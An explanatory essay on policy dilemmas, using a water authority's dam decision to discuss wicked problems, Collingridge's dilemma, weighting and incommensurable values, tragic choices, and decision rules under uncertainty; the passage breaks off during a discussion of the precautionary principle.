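# Policy dilemmas: deciding when no option is satisfactory, and when to defer an irreversible choice

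## What makes a policy choice a dilemma

A policy dilemma is a choice in which every available option sacrifices something important, so none is satisfactory. Governments face such choices in land use, public health, energy and the control of new technologies such as advanced artificial intelligence. They still have to decide, and leaving things as they are is one of the options, with its own drawbacks. Planners and political scientists have asked why some public problems resist solution, while economists and decision theorists have worked on comparing options whose results are uncertain. Technology researchers have asked how long a society can wait before a mistake becomes too expensive to correct.

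For example, a growing city is running short of water, and its water authority could dam a river in the hills to create a reservoir. The dam would secure the supply but flood a valley with a village, some farms and an old woodland. Without it, the authority expects to ration water in dry summers.

### Four sources of difficulty

The authority's choice is hard for four separate reasons, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

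First, values conflict. The villagers would lose their homes so that people in the city could have a dependable water supply, and many people would not express the worth of the woodland as a quantity of water. Even if everyone agreed on how much water the dam would deliver and exactly what it would flood, they could still disagree about building it, so another survey of the river would not help. Some of these values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing gains in one against losses in another. People can address such a conflict through argument about priorities, negotiation, compensation, or a decision by a body whose authority both sides accept.

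The consequences are also unknown, because nobody can say how much rain will fall over the next fifty years or how fast the city will grow. A survey or a small trial may well help here, and so may an option that works tolerably in both wet and dry decades. When experts cannot agree even on the probabilities or on how the system works, the problem is called deep uncertainty, and more study may not narrow the range of possible outcomes before the authority has to decide.

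Other actors also respond to whatever the authority does. A secure supply may attract new housing and industry that uses more water, until the shortage returns. Landowners in the valley may go to court, or put up buildings in the hope of compensation. An analysis that treats their behaviour as fixed will misjudge the result even with a perfect rainfall forecast. The remedies change people's incentives and expectations. They include a higher price for water, limits on building, or a contract with the towns downstream before work begins.

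Finally, flooding the valley is irreversible. The authority can lift rationing within a week, but it cannot restore a woodland that has spent ten years under water. This matters because people may learn something, or come to value something differently, after the valley has gone. If the authority knew that the dam was right and that nobody's view would ever change, it would lose nothing by building something it could not remove. The remedies for permanence concern timing and size, for instance delaying, building in stages, or trying a step that is easier to reverse.

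Political scientists use a similar separation. Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, sort public problems by how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far people agree on norms, values and interests. A problem is "structured" when both are high and "unstructured" when both are low. In the cases in between, people either share the goal but lack the knowledge to reach it, or have the knowledge but still disagree about the goal. The scheme does not treat irreversibility separately, but it helps expose the common error of treating problems as structured when they are not. Hoppe and Turnbull think that those in power are strongly inclined to do this. A water authority makes this mistake when it answers the villagers' objections with a better hydrological model.

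### First checks on the options

Some apparent dilemmas come from a badly drawn list of options, so it is worth checking the list before weighing anything.

One check is to look for dominated options. An option is dominated if another option is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. Suppose the authority is considering two dam sites, and the northern one would flood more homes, cost more and hold less water than the southern one. The authority can rule out the northern site without deciding how much a home is worth against a cubic metre of water, because the test requires no trade-off between values. But the test rarely leaves only one option, and its result holds only for the counts the authority has listed. If the southern site also contains the region's last colony of a rare orchid, and the authority left orchids off its list, the northern site was not dominated.

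Another check is whether the list has left out a third option. "Build the dam or ration water" implies that nothing else is possible, which may be false. The city might repair leaking mains, raise the price of water in summer, buy water from farmers, or recycle waste water. Any of these may be too small or too expensive, but the authority has to show that. People who favour a project have a reason to present it as the only alternative to disaster, and its opponents may be just as quick to promise that repairs will be enough.

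The authority can also ask whether it has to make the whole choice at once. It may be able to split the decision by building a lower dam that spares the village, or to take the cheap, reversible steps first. It could repair the mains and observe demand for three years, while keeping the dam site free of new building. Splitting fails when half a dam gives less than half the benefit, and sequencing fails when the early steps take longer than the city has. If none of these checks resolves the choice, it is a dilemma in the full sense.

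### Wicked problems and their critics

The checks assume that somebody can state the problem and list the options. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that planners of social policy can do neither definitively. They wrote that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail", because science developed to deal with "tame" problems and the problems of social policy are "wicked", by which they meant unruly, not immoral. Chess was their example of a tame problem, since its goal and rules are clear. Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber’s Dilemmas*, describe the two approaches to planning that the paper attacked. In the older one, experts identified a social problem and prescribed a solution, much as an engineer would. In the other, which emerged after the Second World War, professionals traced the causes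 of a problem through the whole social and technical system. The public had rejected many of the results, and Rittel and Webber wanted to explain why.

They listed ten properties of wicked problems, which come down to three ideas.

The problem has no definitive formulation. People can always see it as a symptom of another problem, and they can explain it in several ways. The explanation they choose determines the remedy. For example, they would call for a dam if they attributed the city's water shortage to a lack of reservoirs, or for a new tariff if they attributed it to low water prices.

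A wicked problem has no stopping rule to show when the work is finished, no complete list of possible solutions, and no final test of whether a solution is correct. Solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and different groups will judge them differently.

The remaining idea, that every attempt at a solution counts and leaves lasting effects, matters most for irreversible decisions. Rittel and Webber called each solution a "one-shot operation" because planners have no opportunity to learn by trial and error. Every problem is also essentially unique, so the last case is an uncertain guide to the next. Yet they wrote that the planner has "no right to be wrong". A city cannot build a dam to find out whether it needed one, because by then the villagers have moved away, the money is gone and new suburbs depend on the water.

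The term became very popular, but a number of scholars now think it does more harm than good. One complaint is that it may describe almost no real problems. Peters and Tarpey surveyed policy experts for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (2019), and the experts saw few policy problems, if any, as having all the attributes on the list. The survey measured perceptions, and a problem may be worse than experts think. Still, if hardly anything meets the full definition, people who call a problem wicked usually mean only that it is difficult.

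The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, object to the contrast itself. They argue that all social problems are wicked on a broad reading of the criteria, and almost none are on a narrow one. They also think Rittel and Webber mistook a simplified picture of engineering for science as a whole. Natural scientists face ill-defined questions too. Disagreements over how to model the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases, for example, are technical in one sense but have large moral and political consequences. Social scientists have also learned a good deal about which policies work. Arrhenius and Roussos cite the field experiments on poverty for which Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo received the 2019 Nobel memorial prize in economics. The two philosophers worry that the label carries an outdated pessimism about social science and so discourages work that might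 help.

Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, go further and reject the concept. They argue that what people call wickedness is mainly political distance between those asking about the problem, and that it becomes severe only when they deliberately keep that distance wide. Practitioners cope by breaking the large question into smaller ones that allow partial answers. In their other paper, Hoppe and Turnbull cite the economist and organisation theorist Herbert Simon, who held that most well-structured problems began as ill-structured ones. Professionals made them manageable over a long period by taking them apart. On this account, nobody can answer "should we drown the valley?" directly, but the authority can find out how much water the mains lose, how demand responds to price, and how many villagers would accept an offer to move.

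Defenders reply that the critics attacked the list and missed the argument behind it. Pesch and Vermaas think the 1973 paper rests on three planning dilemmas. First, a plural society has no theory of the public good that all its members accept. Second, better planning methods cannot remove a problem's wickedness. Third, the demand for equality conflicts with the differences in what groups want. Pesch and Vermaas say administrators have reduced wickedness to complexity and then built tools to manage complexity, which leaves the disagreement about ends unresolved. They want officials to treat public opposition as a chance to learn. Sweeting takes a narrower position in *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems through the Cybernetic Concepts* (2024). He keeps wicked and tame as two types of difficulty but no longer ties them to social and scientific subject matter.

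The critics seem right about the category, and the defenders about one of its causes. A field experiment can show which of two programmes does more against poverty, but no experiment can show how much a village should give up for a city. Study can answer some of these questions, which is a reason to separate them. Peters and Tarpey similarly conclude that the individual attributes remain useful even though the category does not. One example is the one-shot property, which belongs to the options more than to the problem. The dam is close to a one-shot operation, but a summer tariff is not, because the authority can change it every year and learn from the results.

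### Collingridge's dilemma of control

How far a decision can be corrected also depends on when someone tries to correct it. David Collingridge called this problem the "dilemma of control" in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, change has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 a government could have altered the design and use of cars with little trouble, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Once those harms were plain, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things.

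Collingridge had little hope that prediction would improve, so he advised making decisions that are easy to correct, a quality he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage far less with his remedies. These include keeping several technical options available, making a system less sensitive to error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. For the city, this would mean several modest water sources instead of one large reservoir.

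Croy finds a gap in Collingridge's argument. Corrigibility costs money, and how much to spend on it depends on how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can predict early on. Croy also rejects keeping as many options open as possible, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and only the options worth having count. Under complete ignorance, he argues, one might as well choose at random. But he places most technologies somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Nobody could foresee the effects of the car in 1908, for example, but people in 1990 could say a fair amount about the electric car. For technologies in this middle range, he recommends pursuing a varied set of designs, including some that are easy to correct.

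The objection shows that one cannot do without prediction altogether, but part of Collingridge's advice is still useful. The authority can tell without a rainfall forecast that ending a contract to buy water is easier than removing a dam. It does need a forecast to decide how much extra to pay for the contract.

### Degrees of irreversibility, and expected value

An irreversible choice is one that cannot be undone, or only with an expense or delay so large that it rules out later options. That second condition makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Collingridge's test, which Croy quotes, suggests judging the degree by how quickly and cheaply people would discover a mistake, how much harm it would do in the meantime, and how quickly and cheaply they could remove that harm. A water contract with a year's notice scores well on all three. A pipeline scores worse, though the authority could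 sell the land and the steel. The dam scores worst, but some of its damage could be undone. Engineers could drain the reservoir and the farms might recover after some years, while an old woodland would need centuries and the village would probably never come back. Asking which losses are permanent is therefore better than asking whether the whole project is reversible.

To decide how much reversibility is worth, analysts usually start from expected value. They calculate an option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An option that gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4 has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40.

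This gives a partial answer to Croy's question about how much corrigibility to buy. Suppose a reversible design costs 10 more than a permanent one, and would save 200 if the project turned out to be a mistake. In terms of expected value, the extra 10 is worth paying if the probability of a mistake is above 10/200, or 5 per cent. The authority only has to judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold, which doesn't require an exact forecast. But it still needs a rough estimate, and it has to value the money, the woodland and the village on one scale. Hydrologists may disagree about the chance of a long drought, and the villagers may refuse to name a price for the valley.

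## Choosing when values conflict

Suppose the hydrologists now agree, and the water authority knows what each option would do. It still has to choose between a dependable supply for the city and the survival of the valley. For such choices, analysts often use weighted scoring, which gives each option a single total.

### Scores, weights and ranges

The manual *Multi-criteria analysis* sets out the usual stages. An analyst establishes the decision's context, identifies the options, and then chooses the criteria for judging them. A table called the performance matrix shows how each option does on each criterion. Sometimes the table is enough, for instance when one option dominates the rest. If it isn't, the analyst turns each entry into a score, often with 0 for the worst option on that criterion and 100 for the best. The analyst then gives each criterion a weight, multiplies the scores by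 the weights, and adds up the results for each option.

Nobody can say whether homes are more important than water without knowing how many homes and how much water are at stake, yet people tend to set weights by asking which criterion is more important. Suppose the options would flood between 0 and 40 homes and supply between 10 and 30 million litres of water a day, and the authority gives homes a weight of 60 per cent and water 40 per cent. The full range of 40 homes is worth 60 points, or 1.5 points a home. The full range of 20 million litres a day is worth 40 points, or 2 points per million litres. With these weights, saving one home justifies giving up 0.75 million litres a day.

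Now the authority drops the most destructive option, and the worst remaining option would flood only four homes. The range for water stays the same. If the analyst stretches the 0-to-100 scale over the new range of homes and keeps the old weights, each home is worth 15 points, and saving one justifies giving up 7.5 million litres of water. That is ten times as much water per home as before, although nobody's view of the value of homes has changed. To keep the original trade-off, the authority would have to cut the weight on homes to about 13 per cent.

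A weight therefore has to refer to a range of outcomes. In one technique, swing weighting, the analyst asks people to imagine an option that is worst on every criterion and to say which single criterion they would move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and they rate the other swings against it. But people often adjust their weights too little when a range changes. It helps to use a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100 homes, whatever options are on the list. The authority can check for the mistake by removing an option that nobody favours and seeing whether the order of the others changes.

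### An option that no weights can rescue

Some difficulties remain even with careful weights. Option A is the full dam; option B is no dam, with rationing in dry summers; and option C is a lower dam that spares the village. The table gives each option's scores for supply and for the valley, then its totals at three weights on supply.

| Option | Supply | Valley | Total, 30% on supply | Total, 50% on supply | Total, 70% on supply | Worst score |
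|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 41 | 55 | 69 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 90 | 69 | 55 | 41 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

C is better than A for the valley and better than B for supply, so neither dominates it, but C cannot win at any weights. If w is the weight on supply and 1 − w the weight on the valley, A scores 90w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 70w, B scores 90 − 70w, and C always scores 50. A beats C whenever w is above 3/7 (about 43 per cent), and B beats C whenever w is below 4/7 (about 57 per cent), so at least one of them beats C at every weight. A and B both score 55 at equal weights, so an option that scored the same on both values would need more than 55 on each to win.

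A rule that looks only at each option's worst score picks C. So does multiplying the two scores, which gives 1,800 for A and B and 2,500 for C. The rules disagree because they treat compensation between values differently. When an analyst adds scores, a large gain in supply can make up for almost any loss in the valley, however little of the valley is left. Under the worst-score rule, no gain elsewhere can make up for a lower minimum. That can be absurd too, because the rule would prefer C to an option with 100 for supply and 49 for the valley, and so give up 50 points to save one. (Some rules for unknown probabilities also look at the worst case, but across possible futures.)

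People who defend adding the scores can reasonably reply that ten points should be worth the same anywhere on the scale, because the scores are supposed to measure worth. If the fall from 50 to 20 means losing the village, and that is far worse than a fall from 80 to 50, the analyst has scored the valley badly and should fix the scores. People who prefer C should first check for this mistake. But some may accept the scores and still want C because they care about balance itself, and no weighting of separate scores can express that preference.

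So whoever picked the formula had already decided how far a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. The authority should discuss this with the people affected before anyone calculates a total. It could also set a floor, a minimum that every option must reach on each value. De Graaf's *Value-Based Governance* (2025) lists this practice among the ways officials handle such conflicts. Only C passes with a floor of 40, but all three options pass with a floor of 15 and C loses again, so the authority also has to defend the level of the floor.

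### When there may be no common scale

All these rules assume that one can compare a score for supply with a score for the valley. Some villagers would deny that. Ruth Chang writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies the word to options as well as values. Two options are incommensurable in this sense when neither is better and they are not equally good.

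The main argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. In the best-known version, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist. The argument has three premises:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with higher pay, is better than the original legal career.
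3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.

If the two original careers were exactly equal, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The improved legal career would then be better than the musical one, but by the third premise it is not. So the original careers are not equal, and by the first premise neither is better.

The authority can use this as a test. Suppose its members are torn between the full dam and no dam, and then learn that the dam will cost £100,000 less than they thought. If the options had been exactly tied, the saving would make the dam the better option. If the members are just as torn as before, the options were not tied, and a small difference in cost is a poor reason to build the dam.

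Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but denies that they are beyond comparison. She thinks there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang argues that one small difference of a single kind cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each earlier sculptor, including Michelangelo. Critics dispute this reasoning, which resembles the puzzle of the heap of sand, where removing one grain never seems to matter although removing many does.

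Other philosophers think the small-improvement argument has a simpler explanation. Some attribute the problem to vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and in those cases it is indeterminate whether one career is better than the other, worse or equally good. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness and incommensurability cannot exist together. But his proof depends on a disputed principle, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counterexamples have weakened it. Another view is that the options have a definite ranking but people lack the knowledge to find it.

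None of these explanations is generally accepted, but they have different implications for delay. If the authority doesn't know which option is better, more study might reveal it. If the options are on a par, or "better" is vague in this case, more study of their effects will not settle the ranking. If two rounds of research have sharpened the authority's forecasts but left everyone as torn as before, missing facts are probably not the main obstacle.

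Whether a choice is justified also depends on the standard used. Under a strict standard, optimisation, an option must be at least as good as every other, so no choice between incommensurable options is justified. The economist Amartya Sen defined a weaker standard, maximisation, which requires only that no alternative is better. Chang's position lies between the two, since she holds that parity can justify a choice but incomparability cannot. Maximisation seems the most practical standard for a public body, because leaving things as they are is also a choice and needs the same justification.

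But a body that follows this standard can go wrong over a series of choices. It might drop its plan for the dam in favour of rationing, and then, after a dry summer, drop rationing for a slightly worse dam. At each step the new option is no worse than the current one, yet the authority ends up with a plainly worse dam than it first planned. Broome answers that a person who reverses a choice should repudiate the earlier one. Chang thinks that people can commit themselves to one of two options on a par and so create a new reason to keep to it. On either view, an authority should record in writing why it chose as it did and, if it later changes course, explain what was wrong with those reasons. An authority that reverses itself several times without such an explanation is probably drifting from one option to another.

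An analyst who records a villager's refusal to name a price as an infinite price, or leaves it out of the calculation, has also misunderstood it. Raz considers someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks being a companion partly means regarding companionship as something one does not exchange for money. This does not make companionship worth more than any sum, and Raz does not think people who choose the money act against reason. Chang objects that incommensurability then seems to depend on which social conventions people take part in. Still, Raz's account explains why villagers may take offence at being asked for a price, a reaction that psychologists have also studied in experiments on "taboo trade-offs".

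### What remains after a justified choice

Even if the authority builds the dam for good reasons, the villagers lose their homes. Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that when someone acts on the weightier of two obligations, the other does not disappear, and they may reasonably regret not meeting it. Philosophers call this a moral remainder. Conflicts between beliefs are different, Williams argued, because someone who finds that one of two contradictory beliefs is false has no reason to keep it.

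Michael Walzer applied a similar thought to politics in "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973). In his example, a politician authorises the torture of a captured rebel leader who may know where bombs are hidden in a city's apartment buildings. The politician believes torture is wrong. Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order and still be guilty of a moral wrong. He also thinks citizens should want leaders who feel this guilt, because someone who felt none would be too ready to order torture again.

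Many people find it incoherent to say that a politician was right to give an order and should still feel guilty about it. If the order was right, they say, he has nothing to feel guilty about. On this view, guilt is at most a useful habit that makes people slow to break good rules. There is also a practical worry that a leader may offer remorse instead of making amends for the harm. Walzer was aware of this, and noted that officials who break moral rules for reasons of state usually go unpunished, although the state punishes people who break its laws for moral reasons.

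Regret doesn't show that the options were incommensurable. James Griffin points out that people may feel a loss even when they clearly prefer what they chose, because it cannot replace what they gave up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who picks two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate and still misses the chocolate. The authority could be quite sure that the dam was the better option and still owe the villagers something.

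It owes them at least compensation, and people can check whether compensation has gone wrong. De Graaf describes three Dutch cases. When Schiphol Airport expanded, nearby residents received insulation against the noise. In Groningen, where gas extraction caused earthquakes, the state paid for part of the damage to houses, and administering the scheme cost another 74 cents for every euro that went to residents. The builders of an extension to Rotterdam's harbour destroyed a nature reserve, and its plants and animals were never restored in another area as the plan had promised.

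The authority could avoid the Rotterdam result by creating the replacement woodland or houses before it floods the valley, while it still has an incentive to finish them. If a loss can't be replaced, the authority can at least state what it sacrificed and for whose benefit. An apology that describes the flooding as an unfortunate technical necessity does not do this, because it leaves out that the authority chose to flood the valley.

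### How institutions manage without a scale

Governments have long made such choices without a common scale. Thacher and Rein (2004), in *Managing value conflict in public policy*, argue that balancing values against each other is only one of several strategies officials use. They identify three others, drawn from crime, retirement and refugee policy. They think each can be rational in the right institution, so rational policy does not always require officials to measure values on a common scale.

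Officials may attend to conflicting values in turn, which Thacher and Rein call cycling. Police forces, for instance, may concentrate on crime until complaints about heavy-handedness build up, and then on relations with the community until people worry about crime again. On the scores for A, B and C, if the authority could switch between A and B every year, it would average 55 on both values, which is better than choosing C. But the average is meaningful only if a good year for the valley can repair the damage of a bad one. Cycling can therefore work for a summer tariff, but not for flooding a village, which later protection cannot undo.

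Even when a policy is reversible, officials may become better at pursuing one value while losing the ability to pursue the other. De Graaf finds that public outrage makes social security policy cycle between efficient rules and attention to individual cases. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal began with one such outcry. In the early 2010s a gang encouraged Bulgarians to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits, which the tax authority paid before checking the claims. After the outcry, a strict law took effect in January 2014. A single mistake could force a family to repay its entire benefit, and the law had no hardship clause. Between 2013 and 2019 the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the scandal.

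De Graaf classifies the anti-fraud policy itself as "bias", meaning that officials put one value above all the others. Warning signs appeared as early as September 2014, when a member of the benefits team circulated the files of families for whom the policy had had "painful outcomes". The team leader was troubled that he could do nothing for them and asked for legal advice. The lawyers told him that everything complied with the law. A later proposal to limit repayments never reached the minister. When staff can see the harm but cannot act on it, the organisation has probably stopped attending to the other values.

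Another strategy is to make a separate body responsible for each value, with what Thacher and Rein call firewalls between them. A conservation agency could defend the woodland while the water authority managed the supply. Each value then has a committed defender, and each body has a task it can manage. However, the conflict tends to return wherever their work overlaps. Many governments have set up environment departments while the departments responsible for production carried on as before, so neither side learned from the other. The strategy is failing if two bodies make contradictory demands about the same site, or if every dispute goes to a minister. Some values are also too closely connected to separate. For example, the public wants police officers to consider liberty while they control crime.

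Officials can also reason from precedent, a method known as casuistry. They compare a new case with earlier ones in which similar values conflicted, and ask which it most resembles. Police officers do this when they judge how much force a situation calls for. The method lets officials consider details that no formula would include, and they can learn as cases accumulate. But it takes time and puts pressure on them, and they may not know what their colleagues did in similar cases. The method has failed when people in the same position get different answers and nobody can point to a relevant difference. Precedent also gives little help when a case is essentially unique, as Rittel and Webber said wicked problems are.

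In *Value conflict and policy change* (2006), Stewart extended the list to six. Besides bias, she added moving towards a value in small steps, and letting policies with different values exist side by side. Small steps provoke less opposition, but they also make it easy for reluctant staff to keep their old habits. When policies with different values coexist, ministers can praise all the values at once, while the staff who carry them out get little help in choosing between them. A vague law has much the same effect. Asking front-line staff what they would do in a typical conflict can reveal both problems. If they give different answers, or say they can't tell from the rules, the ministers have passed the choice down to them.

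### Tragic choices and the kidney machines

These conflicts are harder to settle in public when lives are at stake. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt distinguish a society's decision about how much of a scarce, life-saving good to provide from its decision about who gets it. The first decision often attracts less attention because the victims of a budget are not named, although it determines how many people will have to be turned away.

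For the second decision, Calabresi and Bobbitt compared several methods, each of which offends some value the society claims to hold. A market lets the rich buy survival, and everyone can see the result. A lottery treats everyone equally but ignores differences that many people care about, and its managers soon face demands for exceptions. An accountable public body has to publish criteria that rank one life above another, which causes outrage. A body that gives no reasons, like a jury, avoids this problem only until people notice a pattern in its decisions. They thought that societies therefore move from one method to another as the faults of each become plain. This resembles cycling, but it is partly meant to hide the sacrifice.

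The early history of kidney dialysis shows such a change of method. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) recounts that permanent failure of both kidneys was always fatal until about 1960. Willem Kolff had built an effective artificial kidney in the Nazi-occupied Netherlands, but doctors could not connect the same patient to a machine repeatedly over a period of years. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, devised a tube that stayed in the patient's arm and made repeated treatment possible. Far more people needed the treatment than the city's new dialysis centre could take.

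Doctors first excluded patients on medical grounds. An anonymous committee of seven, most of them laypeople, then chose among the rest. In 1962 the journalist Shana Alexander described its work in *Life* magazine. The members considered factors such as a patient's dependants, income, education, occupation and future prospects. Critics objected that the committee was measuring social worth by the standards of its own middle-class members. The committee had worked quietly for a time, but it could not easily defend those standards once the public knew about them.

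In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, to almost everyone with permanent kidney failure. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, Congress changed the first decision, how much treatment to provide, and so removed most of the second, who should receive it. Most dialysis patients no longer needed to be chosen by selection committees, though the programme cost far more than its supporters had predicted. Congress made no comparable promise to people with other fatal diseases.

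## Choosing when probabilities are unknown or disputed

To calculate an expected value, the water authority needs a probability for every outcome, but often nobody can supply one. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the probabilities, as an insurer roughly knows how many houses will burn down next year. Under uncertainty, which many writers call ignorance, the probabilities are unknown or do not exist. Deep uncertainty is a broader term that can also include disagreement about how good or bad each outcome would be.

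The best-known rules for decisions under ignorance, where probabilities are unknown, require a complete table of options and outcomes. People facing deep uncertainty may not be able to agree on one.

### Three rules and three answers

Suppose a company offers the city a new chemical that would make waste water drinkable. It will turn out to be either harmless or harmful to health. The regulator can permit it, ban it, or permit it with conditions, such as limiting it to a few plants and regularly testing the blood of people who drink the water. The table scores all the effects on one scale, with 0 for the present situation. It also shows each option's regret, which is the difference between its score and the best option's score in the same future.

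| Option | Pays if harmless | Pays if harmful | Worst result | Regret if harmless | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Conditions | 60 | −30 | −30 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

No option dominates another. Decision theorists agree on rejecting dominated options, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), but choosing among the rest is harder.

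The best-worst-case rule, or maximin, picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that is the ban, whose result is never below 0. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the conditions option, with a largest regret of 40, compared with 100 for each of the others.

The option with the highest expected value depends on the chance of harm, p. Permitting is worth 100 − 200p, conditions are worth 60 − 90p, and a ban is worth 0. Permitting is best if p is below 4/11, or about 36 per cent. Conditions are best between 36 and 67 per cent, and the ban is best above that.

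Critics of the best-worst-case rule usually object that it depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are (described in Puppe and Schlag 2006). Suppose the regulator adds a third future in which an earthquake wrecks the city's pipes. The payoffs there are −499 for permitting, −500 for conditions and −501 for a ban. The rule switches from the ban to permitting because permitting scores two points higher in a disaster that the decision hardly affects. The regret rule still picks conditions, because the regrets in the earthquake are only 0, 1 and 2.

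This is one reason planners like the regret rule. In Britain, National Grid has used it to assess each year which reinforcements to the electricity network to start. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of home heating, which may come to depend on hydrogen or on electric heat pumps. They see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to the two outcomes. The cost of hydrogen pipes would affect the worst case, but it cancels out of the regrets if the planners' decision cannot change it. Public bodies also value a fixed procedure that protects them from accusations of favouring one firm.

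### How an unchosen option changes the choice

The regret rule has a well-known defect. Suppose someone proposes a fourth option, a subsidy to install the chemical in every town at once, which yields 200 if the chemical is harmless and −150 if it is harmful. The best result in the harmless future is now 200, so all the regrets in that future change.

| Option | Regret if harmless | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
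|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ban | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Conditions | 140 | 30 | 140 |
| Subsidy | 0 | 150 | 150 |

The rule now picks permitting instead of conditions, although the regulator has learned nothing new about either and does not choose the subsidy. This breaks a principle economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, and some decision theorists still regard it as decisive.

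It also lets people manipulate the decision. The company could propose the subsidy only to make permitting look moderate, and the tactic would work just as well if the subsidy lost 10,000. Opponents could likewise propose a ban combined with a costly rival process, which pays 100 if the chemical is harmful and −200 if it is harmless. If the regulator adds this option to the original three, the largest regrets are 200 for permitting, 130 for conditions, 100 for the ban and 300 for the ban with the rival process, so the ban alone wins. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable decoy can make any option win if that option is the outright best in one future.

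The economist Charles Manski defends the rule in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). An option's largest regret is the furthest it can fall short of the best available choice, so an option whose largest regret is small is close to the best in every future. When the rule picks a single option, no other option dominates it. He concludes that breaking the independence principle is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. Defenders can add that how good a choice is depends on what else was possible. If the city could have gained 200, banning a harmless chemical is a bigger mistake than it first seemed.

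That reply works for a genuine option but not for a decoy, so the regulator should check whether anyone could and would carry out a new proposal. Only proposals that beat every existing option in at least one future need this check, because no others can change the choice without being chosen themselves.

The point about dominance is also weaker than it sounds, because once the subsidy is on the list, permitting is not the best option at any probability of harm. The subsidy has a higher expected value than permitting whenever p is below 67 per cent, and the ban does whenever p is above 50 per cent. Tossing a coin to choose between the subsidy and the ban would also be better than permitting. It would yield the same 100 on average if the chemical is harmless, and would lose less than permitting, 75 on average, if it is harmful.

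Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes extreme proposals less influential. In this example, the rule then picks conditions whether or not the subsidy is among the options.

Splitting a decision into parts can also change the result. Anderson and Zachary imagine two identical projects. Skipping a project costs 0 in one future and 4 in another, while building it costs 3 in the first and 0 in the second. Two agencies deciding separately would each build, because the highest possible cost is 3 for building and 4 for skipping. A single agency deciding on both projects would build only one, because its highest possible cost would then be 4, compared with 8 for building neither and 6 for building both. Minimax regret and the best-worst-case rule both give these results, so officials who use either rule should decide related projects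 together.

### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers often deal with unknown probabilities through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds this sensible because regulators rarely have conclusive proof of harm. But it does not tell a regulator which measure to choose, such as whether to ban a chemical or require blood tests.

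The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The regulator would ban the chemical until the company showed that it was safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein objects that the strong form leads "in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden. If the city bans the chemical, it may have to ration water in a heatwave or flood the valley, and it can't prove that either is safe. The ban looks safe in the table only because the present situation has a score of 0. The ban's regret of 100 shows how much the city might lose by choosing it.

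Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a way of making firms responsible for researching the risks of their products and proving them safe. This answers part of the objection, because a rule about who must supply the evidence gives direction, and the company is better able than the villagers to pay for tests. But someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and people may suffer while the company collects it.

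Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing about climate change, instead limits when the principle applies. He borrows three conditions that John Rawls set for using the best-worst-case rule:

1. The parties lack information about the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt it.
2. They care little about what they might gain by taking the risk.
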